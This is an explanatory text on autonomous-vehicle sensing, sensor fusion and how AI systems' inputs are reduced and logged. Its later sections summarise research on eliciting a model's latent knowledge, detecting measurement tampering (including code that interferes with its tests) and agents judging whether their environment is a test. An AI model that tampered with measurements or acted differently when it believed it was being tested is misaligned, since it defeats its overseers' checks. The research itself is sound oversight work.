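A lidar times the reflections of its own laser pulses. A pulse that returns after time $t$ has hit a surface at distance $ct/2$, where $c$ is now the speed of light. A surface 100 metres away returns the pulse after 667 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the distance by 15 centimetres. The measurement doesn't depend on the object's size, so lidar can distinguish a child at 67 metres from an adult at 100 metres when a single image cannot. It works in the dark. A return also shows that nothing on the way to the surface reflected much light, which is good evidence that the path is clear.

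Lidar measurements are sparse compared with a camera's pixels. *CrossLiDAR* (2026) describes the roof lidar in Waymo's public research dataset, which takes 64 rows of 2,650 measurements per full circle. At 100 metres, neighbouring measurements in a row are 24 centimetres apart. If the rows span 20 degrees vertically, they are about 55 centimetres apart at that distance. A person 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall would then produce about 160 measurements at 20 metres but only six or seven at 100 metres. Those six or seven locate an upright object quite precisely, but they hardly show that it is a person, let alone which way the person is facing.

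Lidar also leaves gaps. The side lidars in the same dataset have a short range, and their scans contain many invalid pixels. A missing return is ambiguous because the pulse may have gone into open sky, hit a surface too dark or distant to reflect enough light, or glanced off wet asphalt. Returns can also mislead. If a pulse reflects off a shop window onto a parked car and comes back along the same path, the lidar places the car inside the shop. Fog and road spray also reflect light back to the sensor, and highly reflective signs can distort the points around them. Waymo says it redesigned its newest lidar to avoid this distortion. A car also needs a camera to tell whether a traffic light is red or green, because lidar cannot show this.

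### Radar

Radar works on the same principle with radio waves, which fog, rain and dust weaken much less than they weaken light. It also measures speed in a single reading, whereas a camera has to compare several images to estimate it. An object approaching at speed $v$ raises the frequency of the echo by $2vf/c$, where $f$ is the radar's frequency. At 77 gigahertz, a common frequency for car radars, an approach speed of 10 metres per second raises the frequency by about 5 kilohertz.

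The Doppler shift measures only movement towards or away from the radar, so a pedestrian walking straight across the beam produces no shift, just like a lamp post. Radar is also poor at separating objects in nearby directions. An antenna of width $D$ can separate objects about $\lambda/D$ radians apart, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength. For a 10-centimetre antenna and a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres, this is 2.2 degrees, or nearly 4 metres at a distance of 100 metres. The radar can therefore register a car stopped in the lane ahead and one on the hard shoulder as a single object. If its vertical resolution is coarse, it can also fail to distinguish the stopped car from a bridge over the road.

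A car's radar can produce ghosts, which are false detections of objects. If the echo from another car bounces off a guard rail, the radar places that car beyond the rail, where there may be only a field. Tracking the ghost over time may not expose it, because it moves in step with the real car. A map or a camera can show that there is no road there.

Newer radars with more antenna elements reduce some of these ambiguities. Waymo (2021) says its imaging radar detects stationary objects as well as moving ones. The radar also helps Waymo's cars recognise that steam rising from utility holes in San Francisco isn't an obstacle. The steam can look solid in a camera image, but radio waves pass through it.

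### Satellite positioning and inertial sensors

A receiver for a *global navigation satellite system* (GNSS), such as GPS, measures when signals from several satellites arrive. It has to work out its three coordinates and the error of its own clock, so it needs at least four satellites. With three, many positions fit the signals equally well unless the receiver has other information, such as its height.

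A car in a tunnel receives no satellite signal. Between tall buildings, a signal may reach the car only after a reflection. If the reflected path is 30 metres longer, the satellite appears 30 metres further away, which can place the car in the wrong street. Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues (2026), in *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*, note that such reflections also make signal strength fluctuate so much in dense cities that it becomes a poor test of whether a signal is genuine. Even a correct position doesn't show whether the road is clear. The car needs a map to learn anything about its surroundings from its position, and the map may be out of date.

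Inertial sensors measure a vehicle's acceleration and rotation without any outside signal, so buildings and tunnels cannot block them. A navigation program adds up the acceleration to get speed and adds up the speed to get position. A constant error $b$ in the acceleration therefore grows into a position error of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}bt^2$$

A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured acceleration makes the estimated position wrong by half a metre after 10 seconds, 18 metres after a minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes. Misjudging the car's tilt by only 0.06 degrees is enough to cause this drift, because an accelerometer measures the effects of gravity and movement together, and some of the gravity is then counted as acceleration. Inertial sensors also give the same readings in a parked car as in one moving at a constant speed in a straight line, so the starting speed has to come from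 another source.

Adding a camera slows the drift because the program can measure movement against landmarks. Aldeen and colleagues report that this combination still drifts on long routes and performs worse in low light, glare, rain or fog.

### Predict, compare, correct

*Sensor fusion* combines readings from different sensors into one estimate. For example, it can combine inertial positions, which are smooth but drift over time, with satellite positions, which can jump about but don't drift. A standard method is the *Kalman filter*, which predicts the state, compares the prediction with a new reading, and corrects the prediction according to the relative uncertainty of the two.

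Suppose a car estimates that it is 100 metres along a street, with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and is driving at 10 metres per second.

1. *Predict.* One second later, the car should be at 110 metres. The squared standard deviation, or *variance*, was 4. If the imprecise speed adds 5, the prediction has a variance of 9 and a standard deviation of 3 metres.
2. *Compare.* GNSS gives 116 metres with a standard deviation of 6 metres, so its variance is 36. The reading is 6 metres ahead of the prediction.
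3. *Correct.* The filter moves its estimate by a fraction of this difference called the *gain*:

$$K = \frac{9}{9+36} = 0.2$$

The new estimate is $110 + 0.2 \times 6 = 111.2$ metres. Its variance is $(1-0.2)\times 9 = 7.2$, so its standard deviation is 2.7 metres, compared with 3 metres for the prediction. The reading made the estimate slightly more precise even though it was twice as uncertain as the prediction.

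The filter gives the lowest possible average squared error if the state changes linearly and the errors are independent, follow bell curves and match the sizes set in the filter. Errors from reflected satellite signals are not independent. Suppose the car is parked at 110 metres, and a reflection makes ten readings in a row show 116. The filter processes these readings as if their errors were independent. Starting from the same prediction, it produces an estimate of 114.3 metres with a calculated standard deviation of 1.6 metres, so the estimate has become less accurate even though its calculated uncertainty has shrunk.

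Engineers can set the filter to reject readings that are too far from its prediction. In the example, a difference of 6 metres is unremarkable, because the expected standard deviation of the difference is $\sqrt{45}$, or 6.7 metres. The filter could safely reject a reading that differs by 30 metres. However, if the car has just left a long tunnel and the filter has underestimated the drift in its position estimate, a satellite reading far from the prediction may be the correct one.

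A filter can estimate a sensor's error as well as the car's position. If the position calculated from the inertial sensors keeps drifting away from the satellite position in the same direction, the likely cause is a constant error in the measured acceleration. Suppose the filter corrects all but 0.001 m/s² of that error before the car enters a tunnel. The estimated position then drifts by 1.8 metres in a minute, compared with 18 metres without the correction.

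Fusion also requires the system to match readings that belong to the same object and the same moment. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in a twentieth of a second, so even a small timing error between sensors can place one object at two distances. A study by You and colleagues showed that timing also matters inside a neural network. In a test of only 16 questions, they shifted SpheraAudio's spatial data in time but left the rest of the audio in place, and its accuracy at finding the direction of a named sound fell from 75% to 25%. When they shifted both together, accuracy was 81%.

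### When sensors fail together

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of obstacles. If their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle in 1 of 10,000 cases. But if 0.5% of situations, such as thick fog, blind both sensors, they jointly miss at least 50 in 10,000, even though each sensor's own miss rate is still 1%. Adding a third sensor with the same miss rate, such as a radar whose failures are unrelated to fog, would reduce the joint misses to about 1 in 20,000.

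The choice of a second sensor therefore depends on what disables the first. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates both cameras and lidar as poor in heavy rain, fog, snow or dust, and radar as very good. In the dark, lidar keeps working when a camera may not. More cameras help with failures that affect one camera at a time. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection* is a recall notice about software that failed to detect a blocked camera in the pillar beside the door. It argues that overlapping cameras keep lane changes safe without that camera. That argument doesn't apply to fog, which affects all the cameras.

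Different kinds of sensor can also share a power supply, a clock or a neural network that was never trained on a certain kind of obstacle. Engineers therefore have to test the assumption that the sensors fail independently, which takes a lot of data. If the joint failure rate really were 1 in 10,000, they would expect only ten joint failures among 100,000 obstacles.

Error rates also depend on how the system combines the alarms. Suppose each sensor also raises a false alarm on 2% of clear stretches, independently of the other. A car that brakes for either alarm misses only 0.01% of obstacles but brakes needlessly on nearly 4% of clear stretches. Requiring both sensors to agree cuts false alarms to 0.04% of clear stretches but raises missed obstacles to almost 2%, twice as many as with one sensor. A system that applies Bayes' rule can do better than either method, because a strong signal from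 one sensor can outweigh a weak "clear" from the other. To do this, it needs accurate estimates of each sensor's reliability in the current conditions.

### Whether a car can drive by cameras alone

Tesla removed radar from its cars from 2021 and ultrasonic sensors, which time high-pitched echoes, from 2022. It now relies on cameras. Most of its rivals combine several kinds of sensor, as the survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) shows:

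| System | Cameras | Lidar | Radar | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 8 to 11 | None | None | |
| Waymo, sixth generation | 13 | 4 | 6 | External microphones |
| Mobileye Chauffeur | 11 | Front unit, depending on use | Long-range, short-range and surround | Camera subsystem independent of radar and lidar |
| Volvo EX90 | 8 outside | 1, absent from a later version | 5 | 16 ultrasonic sensors |

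Waymo has also been removing sensors. Its sixth-generation system has 42% fewer in total than the previous one, which had 29 cameras and five lidars according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*. But Waymo has kept cameras, lidar and radar, which makes sense if the main concern is failures shared by sensors of the same kind.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that people drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial neural networks are the way to a general solution to self-driving. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said in January 2026 that the cameras already provide enough information and the difficulty is extracting it, according to New India Abroad.

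People drive mostly by sight, so driving at the human level mainly by sight is possible in principle. In a talk covered by Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026), Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called cameras alone a reasonable choice for roughly matching human performance or for assisting a driver.

The comparison with human drivers doesn't prove that a particular set of cameras matches human eyes, or that current neural networks can extract as much from an image as a brain can. John Krafcik, a former head of Waymo, told an interviewer that human vision is far more capable than the vision of Tesla's cars (Electrek, 2026). People can also move their heads to look around an obstruction, hear sirens and feel the car slide.

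The comparison also doesn't measure how much safer than people a camera-only car could be. Such a car could avoid many crashes without better information, because it looks in every direction at once and never gets tired or drunk. It would still lack information in the situations where people crash because they can't see. Dolgov claims that with weak sensing, safety stops improving long before it reaches the level a driverless car needs. He showed a pedestrian in a Phoenix dust storm and children chasing dogs across an unlit street, with the lidar view clear and the camera images almost useless. These scenes prove that lidar can capture information that cameras miss, but a few selected examples can't show how often that information prevents a crash. The dust example also seems to conflict with lidar's poor rating in dust, though a thin cloud may blind a camera without stopping a laser.

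Musk's second argument is that additional sensors can make a car worse. He wrote that vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. In 2025 he added that lidar and radar reduce safety because of "sensor contention", according to Electrek (2025). This can be true of a real system that combines its sensor readings badly, though not of an ideal one, which could ignore the radar whenever it was unhelpful. Suppose a camera measures the sideways position of the car ahead with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and a radar measures it with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the software wrongly treats them as equally precise and averages them, the standard deviation rises from the camera's 0.3 metres to 0.52 metres. With the correct weights, it falls slightly to 0.29 metres.

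Musk may therefore have been right about Tesla's radar and software in 2021. Tesla also said that its camera-only cars had matched or improved on the active safety ratings of its radar-equipped ones, according to Thubron's *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles*. Those ratings assess driver assistance in standard tests, so they are weak evidence about driverless cars in fog. The averaging example supports using better weights as much as it supports removing the radar. Dolgov acknowledges that more sensors bring more complexity as well as higher performance, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026).

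The dispute is also about cost. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes Tesla as claiming that cameras and enough real-world data can match sensor fusion at a fraction of the hardware cost. Waymo replies that sensors get much cheaper with each generation. Falling prices weaken Tesla's case for leaving out lidar, but they don't affect whether cameras are sufficient.

The most direct test would be to remove sensors from a single system, one kind at a time. *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that it did this in training and that perception was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them missing. The article gives no figures and notes that the result doesn't settle the debate. Waymo also has a commercial interest in the outcome. A system designed around three kinds of sensor may do worse with one missing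 than a system designed from the start to use only cameras.

Road records are less direct but cover far more situations. According to Electrek's summary of Waymo's safety report, Waymo's cars had 94% fewer serious-injury crashes over 220 million miles than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Tesla reports 380,000 driverless miles. Even if Tesla had no serious-injury crashes in that distance, this would show with 95% confidence only that its rate was below about one per 127,000 miles, a limit far above the human rate. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, also says Tesla's robotaxis crash about three times as often as human drivers, even with a safety monitor on board. That comparison depends heavily on how many minor human crashes go unreported.

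Waymo's record is strong evidence that its whole system works, but it doesn't show how much lidar and radar contribute. The two companies also differ in their software, experience and service areas, and Waymo uses detailed maps, which *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) describes as an additional input that helps in poor visibility. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said that no statistical comparison with other companies' systems was possible because they don't publish comparable safety figures (Fortune, 2025).

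A car that can't see far can also slow down. On a wet road, with braking of 4 m/s² and a reaction time of half a second, a car that can see 30 metres ahead can stop in time from about 49 km/h. If radar reliably detects stopped vehicles at 100 metres, the same car can avoid hitting them at up to about 95 km/h. A camera-only car with poor visibility may therefore have to drive more slowly but can remain safe, provided it detects how little it can see. A federal investigation has questioned whether Tesla's system does this.

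## How input channels are engineered and logged

Engineers design input channels mainly to save money and computing time. Each stage of a channel can permanently discard information about the surroundings, but it may also make the remaining input easier to use.

### A photograph

A photograph of 4000 × 3000 pixels takes up 36 megabytes at one byte per pixel for each of three colours. Most cameras compress it into a JPEG file by dividing the picture into small blocks, describing each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounding off the fine patterns most heavily. People rarely notice this in a landscape, but small print consists largely of fine patterns, so it loses more detail. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide to sending images to its Claude models, warns that heavy compression can make text hard to read and that repeated compression does more damage.

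Software then often shrinks the picture. If it reduces the long side to 1500 pixels, the result is 1500 × 1125, or 1.69 million pixels, 14% of the original 12 million. Each new pixel averages about seven old ones, which reduces random noise by a factor of about 2.7. But lettering that was 16 pixels high is now 6 pixels high and probably illegible. A system that only needs to know whether the shop is open may still be able to tell if the door is standing open, but not if it has to read the opening hours.

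The model receives the picture as square patches, each of which becomes one or more *tokens*, the units in which a language model takes in text and images. Claude's patches are 28 pixels wide, and those of GPT-6 Astra are 32. More patches cost more computing time, so developers limit their number. Under the resizing rule in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* and the limits that OpenAI publishes in its image guide, the 4000 × 3000 photograph reaches the model at roughly these sizes:

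| Model and setting | Size after resizing | Pixels kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" detail | 4000 × 3000 | 100% |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2212 × 1659 | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" detail | about 1830 × 1370 | 21% |
| Older Claude models | 1269 × 952 | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" detail | 512 × 384 | 1.6% |

In *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*, Pola measured how such a reduction affects accuracy. On MMMU-Pro Vision, a test of academic questions shown as images, GPT-5.5 scored 79.0% at the automatic setting but 65.2% at low detail, even though it did about 1.6 times as much reasoning on the shrunken images. The extra reasoning made each question slightly more expensive.

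Shrinking is easy to overlook because the model still returns an answer. Suppose a program sends an older Claude model a 1920 × 1080 screenshot as an ordinary image and asks where to click. The API, through which the program reaches the model, reduces the screenshot to 1456 × 819. A button at position (1000, 500) is now at about (758, 379), and if the program clicks there without converting back, it misses by 242 pixels sideways and 121 vertically. Anthropic offers a setting that alerts the developer by rejecting an oversized image instead of shrinking it, and its tools for operating a computer reject oversized screenshots by default. GPT-6 Astra's "original" setting has a similar safeguard. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6000 × 6000 image, which needs 35,344 patches at that setting on GPT-5.6 and exceeds the limit of 30,000. Attackers can also exploit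 silent shrinking by designing an image whose content changes when software reduces it.

A developer can keep fine detail by cropping. A 1500 × 1125 pixel crop around the shop door has as many pixels as the shrunken image of the street, but it keeps the opening hours legible and leaves out the rest of the street. An agent with a cropping tool can look at the whole scene at low resolution, then request the part it needs.

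Neither company's models receive a picture's metadata, such as the time and location that a phone attaches to it. A developer who wants the model to know when someone took the picture has to supply the time as text. Dropping the metadata removes good evidence about the surroundings, but also false location tags.

### A video

Google's *Video understanding* gives a default rate of one frame per second for its Gemini models and warns that fast action may lose detail. If an event lasts $d$ seconds, frames are $T$ seconds apart and the event starts at a random moment, the probability that at least one frame falls within it is

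$$P = \min(1, d/T)$$

If a thief takes 0.2 seconds to slip a phone into a pocket, video sampled at one frame per second has a one in five chance of showing it. If the thief did this ten times at unrelated moments, the chance that at least one frame would show it is 89%. But a lamp that flashes for 0.2 seconds exactly once a second is lit either in every frame or in none, however long the recording is.

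Five frames per second would guarantee one frame of the hand, but the model would need two to see which way the hand was moving, and guaranteeing two takes ten frames per second. Google lets developers raise the rate, but the extra frames fill up the *context window*, the amount of input a model can work with at once. A frame takes 66 tokens at low resolution or 258 at high resolution, and a second of sound takes 32. Google says a window of a million tokens holds up to three hours of video at the default settings. By the same figures, it would hold about 46 minutes at five low-resolution frames per second and about two minutes at 30 high-resolution frames per second. Google's *Media resolution* recommends a setting of up to 1,120 tokens for a still image, about 17 times as many as a low-resolution video frame gets.

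The sound is also reduced, to a single channel at one kilobit per second, which removes any delay between two microphones.

Some Gemini models have an "agentic" mode in which the model chooses which parts of a video's transcript, frames and sound to load. Google claims that this uses up to 88% fewer tokens on long videos and improves quality by about 7%. The model can examine an important moment at a higher frame rate, which fixed sampling at one frame per second can't do. But it has to find that moment first. If it searches the transcript for an argument, it may never load the frames in which someone takes a phone without speaking.

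Claude doesn't accept animations. If a user sends an animated picture of a door opening, Claude receives only the first frame, in which the door is shut.

### A web page

According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the API retrieves a web page's text for Claude, so a price that appears only in a picture may not reach it. The tool doesn't support pages that use JavaScript to build their content in the browser. In *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, rhyannonjoy tested the tool on a long programming tutorial of this kind. Claude received the title, a notice and a placeholder for a menu, but none of the instructions for the programming languages.

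Long pages may also be too expensive to load in full. Anthropic estimates that a typical 500-kilobyte research paper is about 125,000 tokens. If a developer sets a limit of 100,000 tokens, Claude would not receive the last fifth, which might contain the paper's limitations section. In another of rhyannonjoy's tests, a 5,000-token limit cut a page off in the middle of its navigation links, so Claude received none of the tutorial that followed. These are one person's tests, and they rely partly on Claude's description of what it received.

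In newer versions of the tool, Claude can write a short program that filters a page before the text enters its context window. The program can remove menus and advertising and leave a few relevant paragraphs. But if it searches for "refund" and the page uses "reimbursement", the relevant paragraph never reaches the model.

The tool also keeps copies of pages to avoid repeated downloads, so the text may be older than the page now online. Each result includes a retrieval time, but that doesn't show whether the page has changed since. When a download fails, the API still returns a success code and puts the error inside the response. Software that checks only the code would record the failed download as a successful reading.

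During a long task, earlier pages and messages may fill the context window. The agent's software then has to delete some of them or replace them with a summary. If the summary leaves out an exception to a shop's refund rule, the agent can later break the rule despite having read it correctly.

### Channels that designers narrow on purpose

Designers sometimes discard information deliberately. A shop that only needs to count its customers can use a camera that reduces each frame to a number inside the device, so nobody can recover a face from the number. Blurring the faces after storing the original pictures protects privacy less, because anyone who obtains the originals can identify the customers.

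A narrow channel can still reveal a secret when combined with other information. Let $S$ be the private fact, $Y$ the reading and $W$ everything else the observer has. Good protection requires $I(S;Y\mid W)$ to be small, and a small $I(S;Y)$ is not enough. For example, if a sensor reports only that someone is sitting at desk 4, a manager who has the seating plan can identify the person, though a stranger can't.

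The theory of comparing sensors has to change when less information is preferable. Zhang and Shell represent a sensor by its *cover*, the collection of sets of states that its possible readings leave open. Suppose a care home wants an alarm when a resident falls. The resident may be asleep in bed (state 1), reading in bed (state 2) or on the floor (state 3). One sensor reports either "in bed" or "on the floor":

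$$A = \{\{1,2\},\{3\}\}$$

Another sensor can give the same two readings but sometimes reports "asleep" as well:

$$B = \{\{1,2\},\{3\},\{1\}\}$$

As with the junction sensor described earlier, $B$'s occasional precise reading guarantees nothing extra for the alarm. Any plan that works with $B$ must also work for both of $A$'s readings, since $B$ can give either one. Zhang and Shell treat such sensors as equivalent if the only question is whether the robot can reach its goal. They add to each cover every reading more precise than one already in it, then compare the results.

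That comparison assumes extra precision does no harm. If the resident doesn't want the staff to know when she is asleep, $A$ is acceptable and $B$ isn't, although both support the same alarm. Zhang and Shell therefore keep a separate ordering based on the original covers. In that ordering $A$ ranks above $B$, because all of $A$'s readings also occur in $B$ and $A$ still covers every state.

Designers also restrict channels for safety. A tool for reading web pages can also leak private data, because an agent could put the data into the address of a page it requests. Anthropic therefore allows its tool to fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message or a search result. Developers can also list the sites the tool may or may not visit. These lists need care because a Cyrillic "а" in a site's name looks the same as a Latin one but leads to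 a different site.

Limiting what a model may say gives less protection than limiting what it receives. Claude refuses to name people in photographs, for example, but it still receives images of their faces, and a log of its inputs will contain them too.

### What a replay can establish

A log may contain raw sensor readings, the processed input that reached the model, the model's outputs and the times of all of these. Which of them an investigator needs depends on the question:

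| Question after a robot hits a box | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|
| Did the camera record the box? | Raw frames |
| Did the input channel remove it? | Raw frames and processed input |
| Did the model fail to use it? | Processed input, output, and the exact model and settings |
| Did the robot brake too late? | Accurate times for readings and actions |
| Was the picture false? | A second source of information |

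To test the model, the investigator gives it the same processed input many times, because many models choose their outputs partly at random and a single replay may not reproduce the mistake. If the model misses the box in 3 of 100 replays, the box was in the input and the original miss was due to chance. If it misses the box every time but detects it in the raw frames, the fault is probably in the input channel.

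A recording is less useful for finding out what a different system would have done. If a robot's new system brakes where the old one drove on, the remaining frames show the street from a place the robot would not have reached. The same problem arises when a software agent sends a database query that the original agent didn't send, because the log contains no response to it. The investigator then needs a simulation, and the result depends on the simulation's accuracy.

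### What the law requires operators to record

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including many used in recruitment, lending and policing, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article doesn't require a copy of every input.

It is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the people who checked the results, and the input data that led to a match. An operator could comply without keeping the images that led to no match. An investigator could then check for false matches, but could not count the people the system should have recognised but didn't.

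Providers and users of high-risk systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Road vehicles have their own approval rules.

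A United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The vehicles must carry a data storage system for automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would take effect in about a month. But the United Nations' formal notice (2026) on draft Regulation No. 185, one of the two sets of rules, is dated 30 July and gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* also expected a January 2027 start.

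Event data recorders in cars usually store data only if a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, point out that a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may therefore leave no record. They advised the British government on a new recorder for automated vehicles, which they compare to an aircraft's black box. It stores the times of events such as a handover of control, an emergency manoeuvre, a sensor fault or a collision, and more detailed data around certain events. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) notes that the driving system could be investigators' only source of information about a crash.

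The detailed data include sensor information, according to a summary of GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*. A correction proposed in April 2026 and listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) made camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs notes that negotiators changed the recording specifications again in June, so the final interval may be different. At 50 km/h, 7 seconds would cover the last 97 metres before a collision. Those images could show whether a pedestrian was visible in good time, but not how often the car failed to detect pedestrians who got out of the way, unless those near misses also triggered a recording.

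European rules for conventional recorders, published on EUR-Lex, don't require manufacturers to install a sensor just to fill a field in the record. But if a car has the sensor and it has failed, the recorder must store that failure, so an investigator can tell a broken sensor from one the car never had.

### Whether complete logs tell the operator everything

An operator could go well beyond these rules and log every input. The argument that this operator would know at least as much about the surroundings as the system does starts from the data processing inequality, as billjackson7 applies it to an agent's estimates. It also has to assume that the log covers every channel and preserves what the model received, and that people can extract from it whatever the model can.

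For a chatbot or software agent, logging every channel is fairly easy. Everything the model receives during a conversation enters as tokens, so its developer can record it all at that one point. This also captures clues that nobody intended to provide. If the agent infers from a slow reply that a server is busy, the timing information that revealed this must have been in its input. A robot is harder to log, because many small processors may each use sensor data that the main computer never receives. Some systems also carry information over from earlier sessions in memory files or by continuing to train, so their operators would need the inputs from those sessions too.

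The log may differ from what the model received. If it contains only the address of a web page, the page may have changed by the time anyone looks. If it contains a compressed copy of a dark video, the compression may have removed the faint difference between a pedestrian's coat and the road. The log can also contain more information than the model received, as when an operator keeps the original 12-megapixel photographs of a street but the model received only 10% of the pixels.

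Even a perfect copy of the input leaves out the background knowledge that the model uses to interpret it, such as which countries use a certain type of electricity pole. The model's developer also has that background in a sense, because it is stored in the model's weights. Let $Y$ be the complete input and $W$ the weights and instructions. The system's estimate $Z$ depends only on these and on random numbers unrelated to the state $X$, so

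$$I(X;Z\mid Y,W) = 0$$

A developer who has both the log $Y$ and the weights $W$ therefore already has all the information about the surroundings that is in the estimate. The argument doesn't work for a company that rents the model and has only the log. It also doesn't show that the developer *knows* what the system knows, if knowledge means being able to make reliable estimates, because the only way to find out what billions of weights imply about a photograph of a pole is to run the model and trust its answer.

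People also have limited time to review logs. A single camera recording 1920 × 1080 pixels in colour at 30 frames per second produces about 670 gigabytes an hour before compression. A thousand cars with 13 cameras each, driving ten hours a day, would record 130,000 hours of video a day. Watching it all at normal speed would take more than 16,000 people working eight-hour days. Text is more compact, but a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, would take about 50 hours to read.

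Investigators don't usually need to look at everything in the logs. They can examine the seconds before a crash, search for a name, or have a second model flag anything unusual. This works well when people can check what the second model flags, but it misses anything that neither the model nor the search terms pick up. In some tasks, such as counting the coloured blocks, people still extract more than the models researchers have tested. So the operator may know more than the system about one part of the scene and less about another.

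### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which people have the system's inputs but may still not know what it knows. An AI operates the doors and machinery of a vault that contains a diamond. It chooses actions using a *predictor*, a model trained to predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People approve a plan if the predicted video shows the diamond in its place.

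Suppose one plan allows a thief to take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video looks normal, but to predict it correctly, the predictor may have inferred that the diamond would be gone and the camera would be recording a picture.

The video would look the same either way, so the predictor must have inferred this from something else, such as the planned commands to the vault's machinery. People have those commands in the log too, but if there are thousands of them, each moving a motor by a few degrees, perhaps nobody could work out their combined effect.

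One possible remedy is to train a *reporter*, an additional network that takes the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply the correct answers for plans that they understand. Two different reporters would fit these examples perfectly. One translates what the predictor represents about the diamond, and the other works out what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answers whenever people are right, so the training examples don't determine which one is learned. In the case of the picture, the first reporter answers "no" and the second answers "yes".

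Better-informed people could label harder cases, perhaps with help from other AI systems. But the reporter might then learn to imitate those people, and it would fail on tampering they couldn't detect. Another proposal is to favour the simplest reporter, in the hope that translating is simpler than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues reply that the predictor might represent the world in concepts so unlike ours that translating would be more complicated. They found a counterexample of this kind to every method they considered and left the problem open.

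"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a search for a method that works in the worst case, so a counterexample only had to be possible to rule a method out. Real networks may be easier to interpret. If a predictor represents "the diamond is there" in a simple form, an ordinary probe might find it. The predictor might also have no such knowledge and have learned only that certain commands are followed by a picture of a diamond. Researchers have to find out by experiment which is true of a given model.

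### Experiments on detecting tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the problem into four text-based benchmarks, which cover a simulated diamond vault, properties of texts, generated stories and the correctness of computer code. Each example comes with several measurements of whether the desired outcome occurred. In the difficult cases, all the measurements are positive, and a detector has to tell whether the outcome occurred or something tampered with the measurements. In the code benchmark, a program that passes every test may be correct or may have interfered with the tests.

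The detectors could use the internal activity of a language model that predicted the measurements well, along with some examples known to be free of tampering. On most of the tests, the best methods did better than simple baselines but fell short of the highest achievable score. The detectors could therefore identify some cases in which every sensor gave a false positive answer, but they could not be relied on to catch them all.

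Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the text. They then trained probes to read the correct answer from the models' internal activity. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the performance gap between contexts where the models answered truthfully and contexts where they didn't, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. This is encouraging for the diamond problem, because a reporter would also have to be trained on easy cases and used on hard ones. However, these models may still represent the right answer in its usual form, whereas a model that has found a new way to deceive a camera might represent the deception in a form that the probe's training examples don't include.

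Another approach looks for answers that the network produces in an unusual way, without trying to translate the model's knowledge. If "the diamond is there" normally results from one pattern of internal activity and now results from another, that is a reason to inspect the vault. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many such detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none was effective for every model and task.

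In all three sets of experiments, the researchers knew the right answers, so they could count the detectors' mistakes. The vault's operator couldn't do that from the log alone. Someone would have to open the door and look, or install a sensor that the plan can't affect.

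## How an agent judges whether its environment is real

A software agent can judge whether its environment is real only from its instructions and what its tools return. For example, before a shop puts a refund agent to work, the developers will probably run it on a copy of the database with invented customers. The lookup tool returns the same kind of text in the test as it would in the shop, and the agent has to work out whether a refund would move any money.

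A *test* is a run that someone sets up to see what the agent does. A *simulation* imitates systems and people, so actions in it affect nobody outside. In a *live system*, actions have real effects. Most tests use simulations, but some use live systems, so an agent that correctly recognises a test still doesn't know whether its actions can hurt anyone.

If a simulation and a live system would produce exactly the same inputs, the agent cannot tell from those inputs which one it faces. The total variation distance between the two input distributions is zero, so the agent can only rely on its prior.

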